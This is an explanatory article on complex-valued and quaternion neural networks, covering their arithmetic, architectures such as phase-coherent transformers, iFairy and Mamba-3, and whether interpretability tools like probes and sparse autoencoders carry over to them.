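# Do interpretability tools work on complex-valued and quaternion neural networks?

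## Complex numbers, quaternions and four ways of reading a neural network

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have developed and tested current methods mostly on transformers, the design behind today's language models, and that how well these methods work on other kinds of networks remains an open question.

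Interpretability tools also mostly assume that the numbers inside a network are real, which rarely comes up because in almost every network they are. But a complex-valued network computes with two-part numbers that have a length and an angle, which suits data such as MRI scans and radar images. A quaternion network computes with four-part numbers whose product depends on the order of the factors. The standard tools mostly treat a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) as a direction in some space, with a single real number for its strength. It isn't obvious how these tools would apply when the strength has an angle, or when multiplying from the left and from the right gives different answers.

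Few papers address the question directly. In *DeepCSHAP*, Eilers and Jiang (2024) knew of no earlier method for explaining complex-valued networks, and warned that algorithms designed for real-valued networks often can't be applied to them directly. In *Towards Explaining Hypercomplex Neural Networks*, Lopez, Grassucci and colleagues (2024) found only a few attempts to explain hypercomplex networks, the general name for networks whose units carry numbers with several parts.

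### Complex numbers as arrows

A complex number z = x + iy has a real part x and an imaginary part y, where i² = −1. We can draw z as an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y). The arrow's length is the magnitude, r = √(x² + y²), and its angle from the horizontal axis is the phase, θ. We can also write z as r·e^(iθ), where e^(iθ) means cos θ + i·sin θ, an arrow of length one at angle θ.

Phase is awkward to work with. It wraps around, so 359° and 1° are close even though the numbers 359 and 1 are far apart. It is also undefined at zero, and a tiny change to a complex number near zero can shift its phase to any angle.

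Adding two complex numbers lays their arrows end to end. Multiplying them multiplies their magnitudes and adds their phases. For example, (1 + 2i)(3 − i) = 3 − i + 6i − 2i² = 5 + 5i, because i² = −1. Magnitudes and phases give the same answer. The number 1 + 2i has magnitude √5 and a phase of about 63.4°, and 3 − i has magnitude √10 and a phase of about −18.4°, so their product has magnitude √50 and phase 45°, which is the arrow to the point (5, 5). Multiplying by a fixed complex number therefore rotates every arrow by the same angle and scales it by the same factor. A single complex weight in a network can only rotate and scale its input, whereas four free real weights acting on the same two coordinates could also shear or flip it.

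The conjugate of z, conj(z) = x − iy, is the arrow's mirror image across the horizontal axis, with the same magnitude and the opposite phase. Multiplying z by its own conjugate gives r², a real number. Multiplying z by the conjugate of a different number w gives an arrow whose phase is z's phase minus w's, which doesn't change if both arrows turn by the same amount. Any computation that compares angles can use this product.

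Magnitude and phase can carry different information. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (2026) gives the example of a quantum wavefunction, where the magnitude describes how probable each position is and the change in phase from place to place encodes momentum. In brain recordings converted to complex form, the magnitude is the envelope of the oscillation and the phase is the point the oscillation has reached in its cycle.

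### Quaternions and the order of multiplication

A quaternion has one real part and three imaginary ones: q = q₀ + q₁i + q₂j + q₃k. William Rowan Hamilton devised them in 1843. Each of the three imaginary units squares to −1, and products of different units run in a cycle, ij = k, jk = i, ki = j, with the sign flipped when the order is reversed, so that ji = −k. Vieira Neto and Valle (2026), in *Ghost Features and Spooky Transfer Learning for Hypercomplex-Valued Neural Networks*, treat a table of this kind as the whole definition of a hypercomplex number system: once the products of the units are fixed, so is every other product. For quaternions the result is the Hamilton product:

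pq = (p₀q₀ − p₁q₁ − p₂q₂ − p₃q₃)
  + (p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ + p₂q₃ − p₃q₂) i
  + (p₀q₂ − p₁q₃ + p₂q₀ + p₃q₁) j
  + (p₀q₃ + p₁q₂ − p₂q₁ + p₃q₀) k

This multiplication is non-commutative, meaning that pq and qp can differ. For example, (1 + i)(1 + j) = 1 + i + j + k, but (1 + j)(1 + i) = 1 + i + j − k. Swapping the factors never changes the real part of the product, and it changes the rest only through terms that mix the two imaginary parts. Two quaternions commute exactly when their imaginary parts lie along the same line or one of them has no imaginary part, so quaternions that all share one imaginary axis behave like complex numbers. Ordinary networks already contain order-dependent products, since matrices do not generally commute. In a quaternion network, the order also matters when multiplying individual matrix entries.

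Quaternions of length one describe rotations in three dimensions, which is why computer graphics and robotics use them. Rotating a point by an angle θ about an axis u means writing the point as a quaternion v with no real part, setting q = cos(θ/2) + sin(θ/2)·u, and computing q·v·conj(q), where the conjugate now flips the sign of all three imaginary parts. With q = (1 + k)/√2, a quarter turn about the k axis, the point i lands on j. Quaternion multiplication depends on order because rotations do. For example, tipping a book forwards and then spinning it to the left leaves it facing a different way than spinning it first. The quaternions q and −q produce the same rotation, so two activations pointing in exactly opposite directions could represent the same rotation.

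Octonions extend the pattern to eight parts. In *PHNNs*, Grassucci, Zhang and Comminiello (2021) built convolutional layers that learn their multiplication rule from data instead of taking it from an existing algebra.

### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. An ordinary layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs are the layer's activations. In a layer of a thousand units, each input produces one point in a thousand-dimensional space. Hypercomplex networks have the same structure, but their inputs, weights and outputs are all complex numbers or all quaternions.

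The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how these points carry meaning. In its usual form, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation is a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of the first feature and the real number x₁ is its strength. In the classic example, from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features work this way, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples even among real-valued networks. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that such features need more than one dimension. Hardly any evidence could refute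 the weak version. Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear representation to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

For complex and quaternion networks, a distinction that Chris Olah drew in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) matters more. He wrote that the usual definition combines two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Linear features combine by addition, and scaling one up or down changes its intensity. Olah thought linearity was much the more fundamental idea. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but many basic questions reopen if features fail to add and scale. He also noted that, under linearity, a multidimensional feature's length represents its intensity, so its meaning can change only if its angle changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in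 Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for changes in angle.

That is close to a description of a complex number. If a feature direction can have a complex strength, its multiples fill a plane with two real dimensions, and if the strength is a quaternion, they fill a space with four. The feature is then no longer one-dimensional in the real sense, but it can still be added and scaled. Magnitude could represent how strongly the feature is present, and phase could represent which member of a family it is, such as Tuesday or Friday among the days of the week. The arithmetic allows this arrangement but doesn't require it, and a trained complex network might just as well use its real and imaginary parts as two unrelated channels.

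### Four tools

According to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, most current interpretability tools use learned features, directions in activation space, or separate models that describe activations in words. The four tools below cover the first two groups and add attribution, which is older.

A linear probe takes one layer's activations for many inputs, with a label for each input, and fits a formula w·h + b that predicts the label from the activation h. It returns the weights w and the accuracy on inputs held back from the fitting. The result can depend heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes that had to tell white discs from black ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that had to tell "my" discs from "yours" reached 99 per cent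 at one of the middle layers. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether later layers use it. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the output.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It takes in activations and rewrites each one as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard pair of equations, an encoder and a decoder:

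f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f(x) is the list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number (or in older versions the total size) of the nonzero strengths. For one of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 entries, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate an entry and names it. In this SAE, the function σ keeps numbers above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero, which requires the numbers to be ordered. Complex numbers have no order compatible with their arithmetic, so the encoder needs a different σ to take complex activations directly.

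Attribution scores how much each part of one input contributed to one output of the network. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, measures how much the output changes when a part is added, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. These methods can disagree even on a simple function. For f(a, b) = ab at a = 2 and b = 3, the gradients are 3 for a and 2 for b. With zero as the blank input, the Shapley values are 3 and 3, which add up to the output of 6.

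Circuit analysis starts with a network, a behaviour to explain and a choice of parts, and returns a diagram of which parts act on which others to produce the behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as two steps, finding the features and then working out how they interact. The parts can be SAE features or plain neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. To test whether a circuit is real, researchers switch a part off, or replace its activation with the one from another input, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

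### When a tool transfers

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) is a precedent for moving interpretability tools between kinds of network. It tested methods designed for transformers on recurrent networks, which read a text while carrying forward a compressed memory. It also introduced a variant of one method that acts directly on that memory. "Transfer" there covered both reusing and adapting methods, and complex and quaternion networks require finer distinctions.

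In the weakest sense, a tool transfers if it runs, meaning that it accepts the network's numbers and returns the right kind of output. A tool can fail even this test. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for deep networks, divides each input's contribution by the input's distance from a baseline. Eilers and Jiang point out that for most complex-valued networks this quotient does not approach a fixed value as the distance shrinks, so they had to construct a new rule for passing contributions from layer to layer. The easy way around such problems is to write every complex number as two real numbers, after which nearly any tool will run.

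A tool can run on a network without its output being faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, collects evidence that all four kinds of tool can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a simple probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results, which is as easy with complex weights as with real ones.

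Complex networks also need a check of their own, for whether a measured phase describes the model or only its weights. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that if a network's weights can be rewritten without changing the function it computes, any measurement that changes as a result describes the weights and not the model. For example, a complex unit may have a nonlinearity that changes a number's magnitude but not its phase. If we rotate all the weights coming into that unit (and its offset, if it has one) by 40° and all the weights going out by −40°, the network gives the same output for every input, but every phase at the unit moves by 40°. Because of this phase freedom, a finding that the unit "sits at 70° for cats" depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. A finding that its phase differs by 90° between cats and dogs still holds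 after the rotation, so it can be a fact about the model.

A faithful output may still be of little use to a person. The complex version of a gradient is a valid derivative, but it assigns two numbers to each pixel, and an ordinary heat map can show only one. SAE entries would also be harder to read. People name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If the entry had a phase, they would also need to sort those texts around a circle, and a quaternion entry would need an arrangement that is harder to picture. Real-valued networks don't set an especially high standard for readability, though. When researchers at Anthropic tabulated three-word patterns stored in small transformers of one to four layers, between a quarter and three quarters of the entries in the tables from their best runs made sense to a reader.

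## Complex-valued networks and how far they have been scaled

Complex-valued networks come from signal processing, where the data is complex-valued before it reaches a network. A radio receiver records each sample as two readings that together give the wave's strength and phase, and a Fourier transform turns a stretch of sound into one complex number per frequency. *Toward Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Waveform Generation* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists radar classification, MRI reconstruction, wireless communication and speech enhancement among the earlier applications. Many of the standard components date from *Deep Complex Networks* (2018), which introduced complex versions of convolution, normalisation and weight initialisation. Since 2025, several groups have also trained complex-valued models on text, which has no natural phase.

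### Inside a complex layer

A complex layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of complex weights, W = W_r + i·W_i. For an input z = x + iy, the product is

Wz = (W_r·x − W_i·y) + i(W_i·x + W_r·y)

In a complex layer, the real and imaginary parts of the input each affect both parts of the output, and the same two real matrices are each used twice. A complex weight is stored as two real numbers, but multiplying by it takes four real multiplications, so there is no single fair way to match a complex network with a real one. In most of the comparisons in *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (Hioki, 2026), the real networks' layers are 1.41 times as wide as the complex networks'. This equalises the number of stored values, but the complex networks still do twice as many multiplications.

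Normalisation comes next in some designs and before the weights in others. It keeps activations at a steady scale, usually by dividing a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *iFairy*, normalise the real parts and the imaginary parts separately. This can change phases. If the imaginary parts of a vector are typically half as large as the real parts, an entry of 1 + i, at 45°, ends up at about 63°. Vishwakarma and Agostino (2026), in *Phase-Associative Memory*, normalise only the magnitudes:

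ComplexNorm(z) = s·(|z| / RMS(|z|))·(z/|z|)

Here s is a learned scale, and z/|z| has length one and the same phase as z, so the phases don't change.

The activation function involves the same choice. A split activation treats the two parts as separate real numbers. The complex version of ReLU is the standard example:

CReLU(z) = ReLU(x) + i·ReLU(y)

A phase-preserving activation changes only the magnitude. The usual one is modReLU, which has a learned real offset b:

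modReLU(z) = ReLU(|z| + b)·z/|z|

For the input z = 3 − 4i, which has magnitude 5 and a phase of about −53°, complex ReLU sets the negative imaginary part to zero and returns 3, with phase 0°. With b = −1, modReLU returns 2.4 − 3.2i, which has magnitude 4 and the original phase. Rotating the input by 90° gives 4 + 3i. Complex ReLU returns this unchanged because both parts are positive, while modReLU returns its earlier output rotated by 90°. Unlike modReLU, split activations such as complex ReLU therefore treat the real and imaginary axes differently from other directions in the complex plane.

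Oh and colleagues use a split version of GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, and add a layer that rounds each phase to the nearest of 128 evenly spaced angles while leaving the magnitude unchanged. The layer is the reverse of modReLU because all its nonlinearity is in the phase. The rounding slightly improved most of their measures of audio quality.

It isn't settled whether phase-preserving or split activations work better. Vishwakarma and Agostino found that real-valued nonlinearities lost phase information in early versions of their language model, and that phase-preserving ones clearly improved the results. But Wang and colleagues trained a much larger language model, with 1.3 billion complex weights, using a split activation that squares the output of ReLU.

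Finally, the network has to turn complex activations into real outputs, such as a score for each possible next word. Wang and colleagues put the real and imaginary parts side by side in one vector and apply an ordinary real matrix. Vishwakarma and Agostino compare the final activation with a stored complex vector for each word and take the real part of the conjugate product. With either readout, rotating the final activation changes the scores. *The Quantum Shortcut* (Nebli, Keibel and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised design in which each score is the squared magnitude of such a product, following the Born rule from quantum mechanics. Rotating the whole activation then leaves the scores unchanged, so its overall phase cannot carry information about the output.

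### Why practical networks lack a complex derivative

Differentiability is a stricter condition for complex functions than for real ones. The ratio (f(z + h) − f(z))/h must approach the same value as h approaches zero from any direction. This means that near z, the function multiplies every small change in its input by approximately the same complex number.

The weight matrix passes this test, but the activations fail it. At z = 3 − 4i, a small step along the real axis changes the output of complex ReLU by the same amount, so the ratio is 1. A step along the imaginary axis doesn't change the output, so the ratio is 0. modReLU fails by less. With b = −1, its ratio at the same point is 1 for a small step directly away from the origin and (|z| + b)/|z| = 0.8 for a small step at right angles to that.

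A different activation would not solve the problem, because the loss that training minimises is real-valued, and a real-valued function is complex-differentiable throughout a region only if it is constant there. Liouville's theorem also implies that any activation that is bounded and complex-differentiable everywhere must be constant.

Training works anyway, because it needs only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the real and imaginary parts. Oh et al. compute the derivatives by writing each complex weight matrix as a larger real one and multiplying by its transpose. Doing this in one operation instead of four cut their training time from 183 hours to 138.

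### Complex and real networks on signals

Complex arithmetic should be most likely to help with data that is already complex. Oh and colleagues tested this with ComVo, a vocoder (a network that turns a compact description of a sound's frequencies into a waveform). Most fast vocoders of this type predict complex numbers but compute them with real-valued layers. ComVo uses complex layers both in the network that generates the sound and in one of the two networks that score it during training.

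One ComVo experiment changed only the generator to isolate the effect of complex arithmetic. It compared a complex generator of 13.28 million parameters with a real one of 13.54 million and another of 27.05 million, which takes up about as much memory as the complex one. The complex generator scored best on all five automatic measures. On PESQ, an estimate of perceived speech quality, it reached 3.74, while both real generators scored 3.63, so doubling the real network's size barely helped. The difference was much smaller in listening tests, where the full ComVo system scored 4.07 out of 5 and the best real-valued vocoders 4.05, with margins of error of 0.05. ComVo was also less than a fifth as fast as Vocos, the real-valued vocoder it adapts.

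On radio signals, a real-valued network did slightly better than a complex-valued one. Hioki trained small transformers to identify, from raw complex samples, how a signal encoded its data. The best real-valued network was right 36 per cent of the time on one version of the task and 39 per cent on another, while the best complex-valued one was right about 35 per cent of the time on both. Complex-valued networks therefore don't always do better on natively complex data, at least at this size.

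### Attention as a comparison of phases

In a transformer, an attention layer lets each position in a sequence collect information from other positions. The layer computes a query for the position that is collecting, and a key and a value for every position it can collect from. It scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The weights are usually computed with softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one.

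Softmax needs real scores. Most complex transformers get them by taking the real part of a conjugate inner product:

s = Re(Σ conj(qⱼ)·kⱼ) = Σ |qⱼ|·|kⱼ|·cos(phase of kⱼ − phase of qⱼ)

The sum runs over the components of the query q and the key k. Components with matching phases add to the score, components a quarter turn apart contribute nothing, and components with opposite phases reduce it. The formula equals an ordinary dot product of two lists containing all their real and imaginary parts, which let Wang and colleagues run it on standard attention software.

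Taking the real part discards the direction of a phase difference, since a key 30° ahead of the query gets the same score as one 30° behind. A network can recover the direction by rotating its keys by 90° first, which turns the cosine into a sine. The scores of one attention head are therefore not enough to tell whether a model distinguishes "ahead" from "behind".

The phases of queries and keys often encode position as well. Wang and colleagues and Vishwakarma and Agostino multiply component j of the query at position m by e^(imθⱼ), and do the same for keys. In the product of a query at position m and a key at position n, these factors combine into e^(i(n−m)θⱼ), which depends only on the difference between the positions. Many real-valued language models do the equivalent by rotating pairs of coordinates. Researchers who measure the phase of a query or key have to remove this rotation before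 interpreting the rest as content.

### Phase-coherent transformers

Hioki's two 2026 papers use small diagnostic tasks to investigate why complex attention had performed so badly outside signal processing. In Copy Memory, the network must reproduce ten symbols after a long delay. In Needle, it must recall the symbol halfway through a sequence of 2,048. In ListOps, it must compute the value of a nested list expression, and in FFT-MNIST, it must identify a handwritten digit from its Fourier transform.

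The usual complex transformer, which applies softmax to the raw complex product, scored 10 per cent on Copy Memory with a delay of 2,000 steps, 10 per cent on ListOps and zero on Needle, all at or below chance. The standard real transformer did hardly any better, scoring 10, 15 and 0 per cent on the same tasks. A real model with screening, a newer form of attention that compares each key with a threshold, reached 100, 70 and 100 per cent. These results don't show that complex numbers caused the complex transformer to fail.

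In May, *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (Hioki, 2026) blamed softmax for disrupting the phases by making positions compete for a fixed amount of attention. The proposed remedy was to normalise the score and apply a sigmoid, which sets each weight independently. A new version in September tested the two changes separately and withdrew that explanation. A sigmoid on the raw score still reached only 15 per cent on Copy Memory and 13 per cent on ListOps, and stayed at chance on Needle.

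The problem was the size of the attention scores. In a freshly initialised network, the raw scores for one query typically differed by less than one part in ten thousand. Softmax turned them into almost exactly equal weights, and the gradient for learning to prefer some positions over others was about as small. After 30,000 training steps, attention was still uniform in every layer. Multiplying the scores by four made no difference, because the required factor was nearer ten thousand and would have changed during training.

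The fix is a scaled cosine score:

s = √d · Re⟨q/‖q‖, k/‖k‖⟩

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the whole query vector, the angle brackets are the conjugate inner product, and d is the number of components. Dividing by the lengths gives a cosine between −1 and 1, and the factor √d brings the differences between scores to a useful size. The typical spread at the start of training rose from 0.000065 to 0.61. With softmax weights, this change alone raised accuracy from 82 to 100 per cent on Copy Memory with a shorter delay, from 13 to 53 on a harder ListOps, from 0 to 100 on Needle and from 38 to 51 on FFT-MNIST (where Hioki measured accuracy on training examples). Both parts of the fix are necessary. When the score was normalised but its scale was too small, accuracy on ListOps also stayed at chance.

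Real networks can use the same fix, so it is weak evidence about whether phase is useful. A real softmax transformer with cosine scores also solved Copy Memory but reached only 26 per cent on Needle, compared with 100 per cent for its complex counterpart. Hioki declines to draw a general conclusion from that gap, because real screening also solves Needle.

In the resulting family of networks, which Hioki calls phase-coherent transformers, the attention weights are real, so they scale the values without rotating them. Hioki proved, and checked the proof by computer, that rotating every input to an attention layer by the same angle rotates every output by that angle. Within such a layer, phases can affect which positions receive attention only through their differences. Rotating the values by an angle that depended on the score lowered ListOps accuracy from 50 to 30 per cent, although another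 rotation rule did little harm.

To test scaling, Hioki trained models of four sizes on ListOps, from 0.10 million to 6.3 million complex parameters. Across that range, the loss fell from 0.996 to 0.849, almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and accuracy rose from 62 to 68 per cent. Accuracy held steady from 2 layers to 20. The largest of these models contains only about a tenth as many real numbers as the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, so the trend is weak evidence about language models of a useful size.

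The most direct evidence that phase matters comes from Path-X, a task in which a network reads a 128 by 128 image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether two points are connected. Hioki combined complex screening attention with a recurrence, a memory that updates at every pixel. Each update multiplies the memory by complex numbers with magnitudes just below one, which rotates each entry by a fixed angle and shrinks it slightly. The model has 2.01 million parameters and averaged 92.7 per cent accuracy over three runs.

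S5, a recurrent model from 2023, had already reached 98.6 per cent, so this result isn't a record. The model is new in how much of it is complex. About 92 per cent of its parameters belong to complex quantities, compared with 38 per cent in S4, the first model to solve the task. With all the angles fixed at zero, the model never did better than chance. When the angles started within a narrow range, it fitted 99.9 per cent of the training examples but got only 53 per cent of new ones right.

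### Language models with complex weights

Wang and colleagues built iFairy, the largest of the fully complex language models discussed here, with the aim of compression. During training, iFairy rounds the phase of each weight in its attention and feed-forward layers to the nearest quarter turn, which reduces the weight to 1, −1, i or −i. Each weight then takes two bits to store, apart from shared scaling factors. Multiplying by any of these four values at most swaps the real and imaginary parts and flips signs, so these layers need no true multiplications. The paper lists only the attention and feed-forward matrices as compressed, although its title refers to all parameters.

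Unusually, the layers also take the conjugate of the input before multiplying by the weights. Each such layer therefore reverses the direction of a phase shift, so turning its input by 20° turns its output by −20°.

Wang and colleagues trained versions labelled 700M and 1.3B on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words). They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. The compressed 1.3B model reached 10.14, against 11.29 for BitNet b1.58, a real-valued model with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1. On seven question-answering and common-sense tests, the compressed model averaged 46.5 per cent, against 45.4 for BitNet and 46.2 for an uncompressed real-valued model based on Meta's LLaMA.

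The uncompressed version of iFairy did better, with a perplexity of 9.34 against LLaMA's 11.25. But the labels 700M and 1.3B count complex weights, so this version holds about twice as many real numbers as the LLaMA model it beat. The training set-up also affects perplexity. BitNet's perplexity at 700M was 12.87 in its original report and 11.51 when Wang and colleagues trained it, close to iFairy's 11.13. The comparison between compressed models is fairer because both need about two bits per weight, and the complex model's lead in that comparison is small. A follow-up method, Fairy2i, converts existing real-valued models instead of training from scratch.

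Vishwakarma and Agostino matched parameter counts more carefully, and in their experiments the real model won. Phase-Associative Memory, or PAM, replaces attention with a complex matrix that stores associations. For each token it shrinks the old matrix slightly and adds the product of a value and a conjugated key:

S_t = γ_t·S_(t−1) + V_t ⊗ conj(K_t)

Here γ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that controls forgetting, and ⊗ forms a matrix of all pairwise products. Multiplying this matrix by a query retrieves each stored value in proportion to the match between its key and the query. In these equations the match is a complex number, so a phase mismatch can rotate the retrieved value as well as weaken it.

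The comparison model has the same structure but uses real numbers, and it is wider so that the total parameter counts match. Vishwakarma and Agostino trained both models on Wikipedia text at five sizes, from 5 million to 100 million parameters. The real model had the lower loss at every size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. PAM's perplexity was 2.18 times the real model's at 5 million parameters and 1.36 times at 100 million.

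Extending both trends suggests that PAM would eventually overtake the real-valued model, but the forecast is unreliable. The curves cross at about 4.5 billion parameters when fitted to loss, but at about 550 million when fitted to perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the true curves must cross at the same size on both measures. The eightfold disagreement suggests that a straight line through five small models can't locate the crossing.

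Vishwakarma and Agostino's normalisation results for PAM also seem to conflict with Hioki's, but they used a different method. They set every component of the queries and keys to magnitude one, which left only the phases. The loss kept falling, but the generated text collapsed into repetition. Hioki divides the whole vector by its length, so the components keep their relative magnitudes. Both results are consistent with networks using phase and magnitude together, which is a reason not to analyse phase alone when interpreting them.

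### State-space models and the return of rotation

Complex numbers have had a longer career in state-space models, recurrent networks whose fixed-size memory is called the state. In the simplest case, the update is

h_t = λ·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

where x_t is the new input, B controls how it enters the state h, and λ controls how the state changes between inputs. If λ is a real number between 0 and 1, old information only fades. If λ is complex, it also rotates at every step. With a fixed angle θ, an input from ten steps ago has turned through 10θ, so its phase records its age.

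S4 (2022) used a complex state. In 2024, Mamba replaced it with a real one, and Mamba-2 then reduced the update to a single real multiplier shared by the whole state. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that complex numbers had not helped with language and that the simpler versions were more efficient. But a positive real multiplier cannot produce a rotation, and these models fail at some very simple tasks. One is parity, or deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which a model can solve by rotating its state half a turn for each 1.

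Nebli and colleagues put complex numbers back into Mamba and into a transformer. Their models forget by shrinking magnitudes, which leaves phases unchanged, although a phase affects the output less as its magnitude shrinks. They compared complex and real versions on three text datasets, using models with 253 million parameters, matched to within 0.02 per cent. Early in training, the complex Mamba needed about a third as many steps as the real one to reach a given loss, and the complex transformer needed about half as many as its real version.

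After the learning rate had finished its initial rise, the complex Mamba's lead on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, grew from 0.321 to 0.354 bits per character. The complex transformer's lead later shrank towards zero on all three collections. Its attention code also ran at half the speed of the real version's, so it saved no time even while it was ahead.

Mamba-3 returns to complex dynamics for a narrower reason, which is to make rotation possible. The input at each step determines how far the state turns. Lahoti and colleagues show that a state of N/2 complex numbers is equivalent to a state of N real numbers in which a small matrix rotates each pair:

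R(θ) = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ]

They then apply a running total of the rotations to the vectors used to write to and read from the state, instead of rotating the state itself. This gives the same outputs with little extra overhead.

As a result, someone inspecting a Mamba-3 layer will find only real numbers, even though the layer carries out a complex-valued computation. The stored state also leaves out the accumulated rotation, so a researcher would have to restore it before tracking how a phase changes over time.

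Lahoti and colleagues trained Mamba-3 models with 180 million, 440 million, 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of text. At 1.5 billion parameters, the basic model averaged 56.4 per cent on a set of language tests, compared with 55.8 for Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, 55.7 for Mamba-2 and 55.4 for a transformer. A variant of Mamba-3 that does more computation per step reached 57.6. At 180 million parameters, the basic model had slightly higher (worse) perplexity than Gated DeltaNet.

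Mamba-3 changes several things at once, and the main ablations on text remove other components but leave the rotation in, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from complex dynamics. The evidence on simple formal tasks is much clearer. On a scale where zero is chance, Mamba-3 scored 100 per cent on parity, while the same model without rotation scored 2 per cent. On arithmetic with brackets, the scores were 88 and 1 per cent. A version of Gated DeltaNet that uses real numbers but allows negative multipliers also scored 100 per cent on parity, and it beat Mamba-3 on arithmetic with brackets with 93.5 per cent, so rotation is not the only solution.

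The table gives the largest version of each design in these experiments. Sizes count complex weights for ComVo, the phase-coherent transformer and iFairy.

| Architecture | What is complex | Activation | Largest size trained | Result against a real baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVo, from Oh and colleagues | The generator and one of two discriminators | Split GELU, plus phase rounding | 13.28M | Complex generator beats a real one with twice the parameters on automatic measures; listeners rate the full system about level with real vocoders |
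| Phase-coherent transformer, from Hioki | Weights and activations; attention weights are real | modReLU | 6.3M | Level with or ahead of real screening on most tasks, slightly behind on radio signals |
| iFairy, from Wang and colleagues | Embeddings, weights and activations; the final readout is real | Split squared ReLU | 1.3B | Compressed model has perplexity 10.14, against 11.29 for BitNet |
| Phase-Associative Memory, from Vishwakarma and Agostino | Embeddings, weights, activations and memory | modReLU | 100M | Behind at every size, with a shrinking gap |
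| Complex Mamba, from Nebli and colleagues | The recurrent state | Real gate that shrinks the state's magnitudes | 253M | Ahead at equal training steps, with a growing lead |
| Mamba-3, from Lahoti and colleagues | The state update, run as real rotations | None on the state | 1.5B | 56.4 per cent on language tests, against 55.7 for Mamba-2; the share due to rotation is unknown |

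## Quaternion networks and networks that learn their multiplication rule

Mamba-3 multiplies by complex numbers using small real matrices in which the same few values appear in fixed positions. Quaternion layers multiply by quaternions in the same way, with a larger pattern. Many quaternion networks differ from ordinary real networks only in having this pattern in their weights.

### Inside a quaternion layer

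A quaternion layer splits its input into four equal blocks, x₀ to x₃, which hold the real, i, j and k parts of a list of quaternions. Its weights are four real matrices, W₀ to W₃. With the weight on the left, the Hamilton product arranges them into one large matrix:

| Output | x₀ (real) | x₁ (i) | x₂ (j) | x₃ (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ (real) | W₀ | −W₁ | −W₂ | −W₃ |
| y₁ (i) | W₁ | W₀ | −W₃ | W₂ |
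| y₂ (j) | W₂ | W₃ | W₀ | −W₁ |
| y₃ (k) | W₃ | −W₂ | W₁ | W₀ |

To compute an output block, the layer multiplies each input block by the matrix in its column and adds the results. Each of the four matrices appears once in every row and once in every column. For example, W₃ maps the i part of the input to the j part of the output, and −W₃ maps the j part to the i part.

A real layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs has 1,048,576 free weights. The quaternion version has four matrices of 128 by 512, for a total of 262,144 weights, a quarter as many. This saves storage but not arithmetic, because the full matrix still has over a million entries. In *Quaternion-Tucker ZigZag Networks*, Barmase (2026) fills in the whole matrix and then runs one ordinary real multiplication. Barmase's 12-layer quaternion model took 53 per cent longer to train for 1,000 steps than a larger real model, partly because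 the quaternion model's feed-forward layers were wider.

The pattern also restricts what a layer can do. Multiplying by a quaternion p scales the length of every quaternion by |p|, so a single weight can't remove the red channel of a pixel and keep the green and blue. Adding more weights doesn't help, because each output still receives the whole input quaternion, rotated and scaled. A layer can select among the four parts only through its activation function or through cancellation between different inputs.

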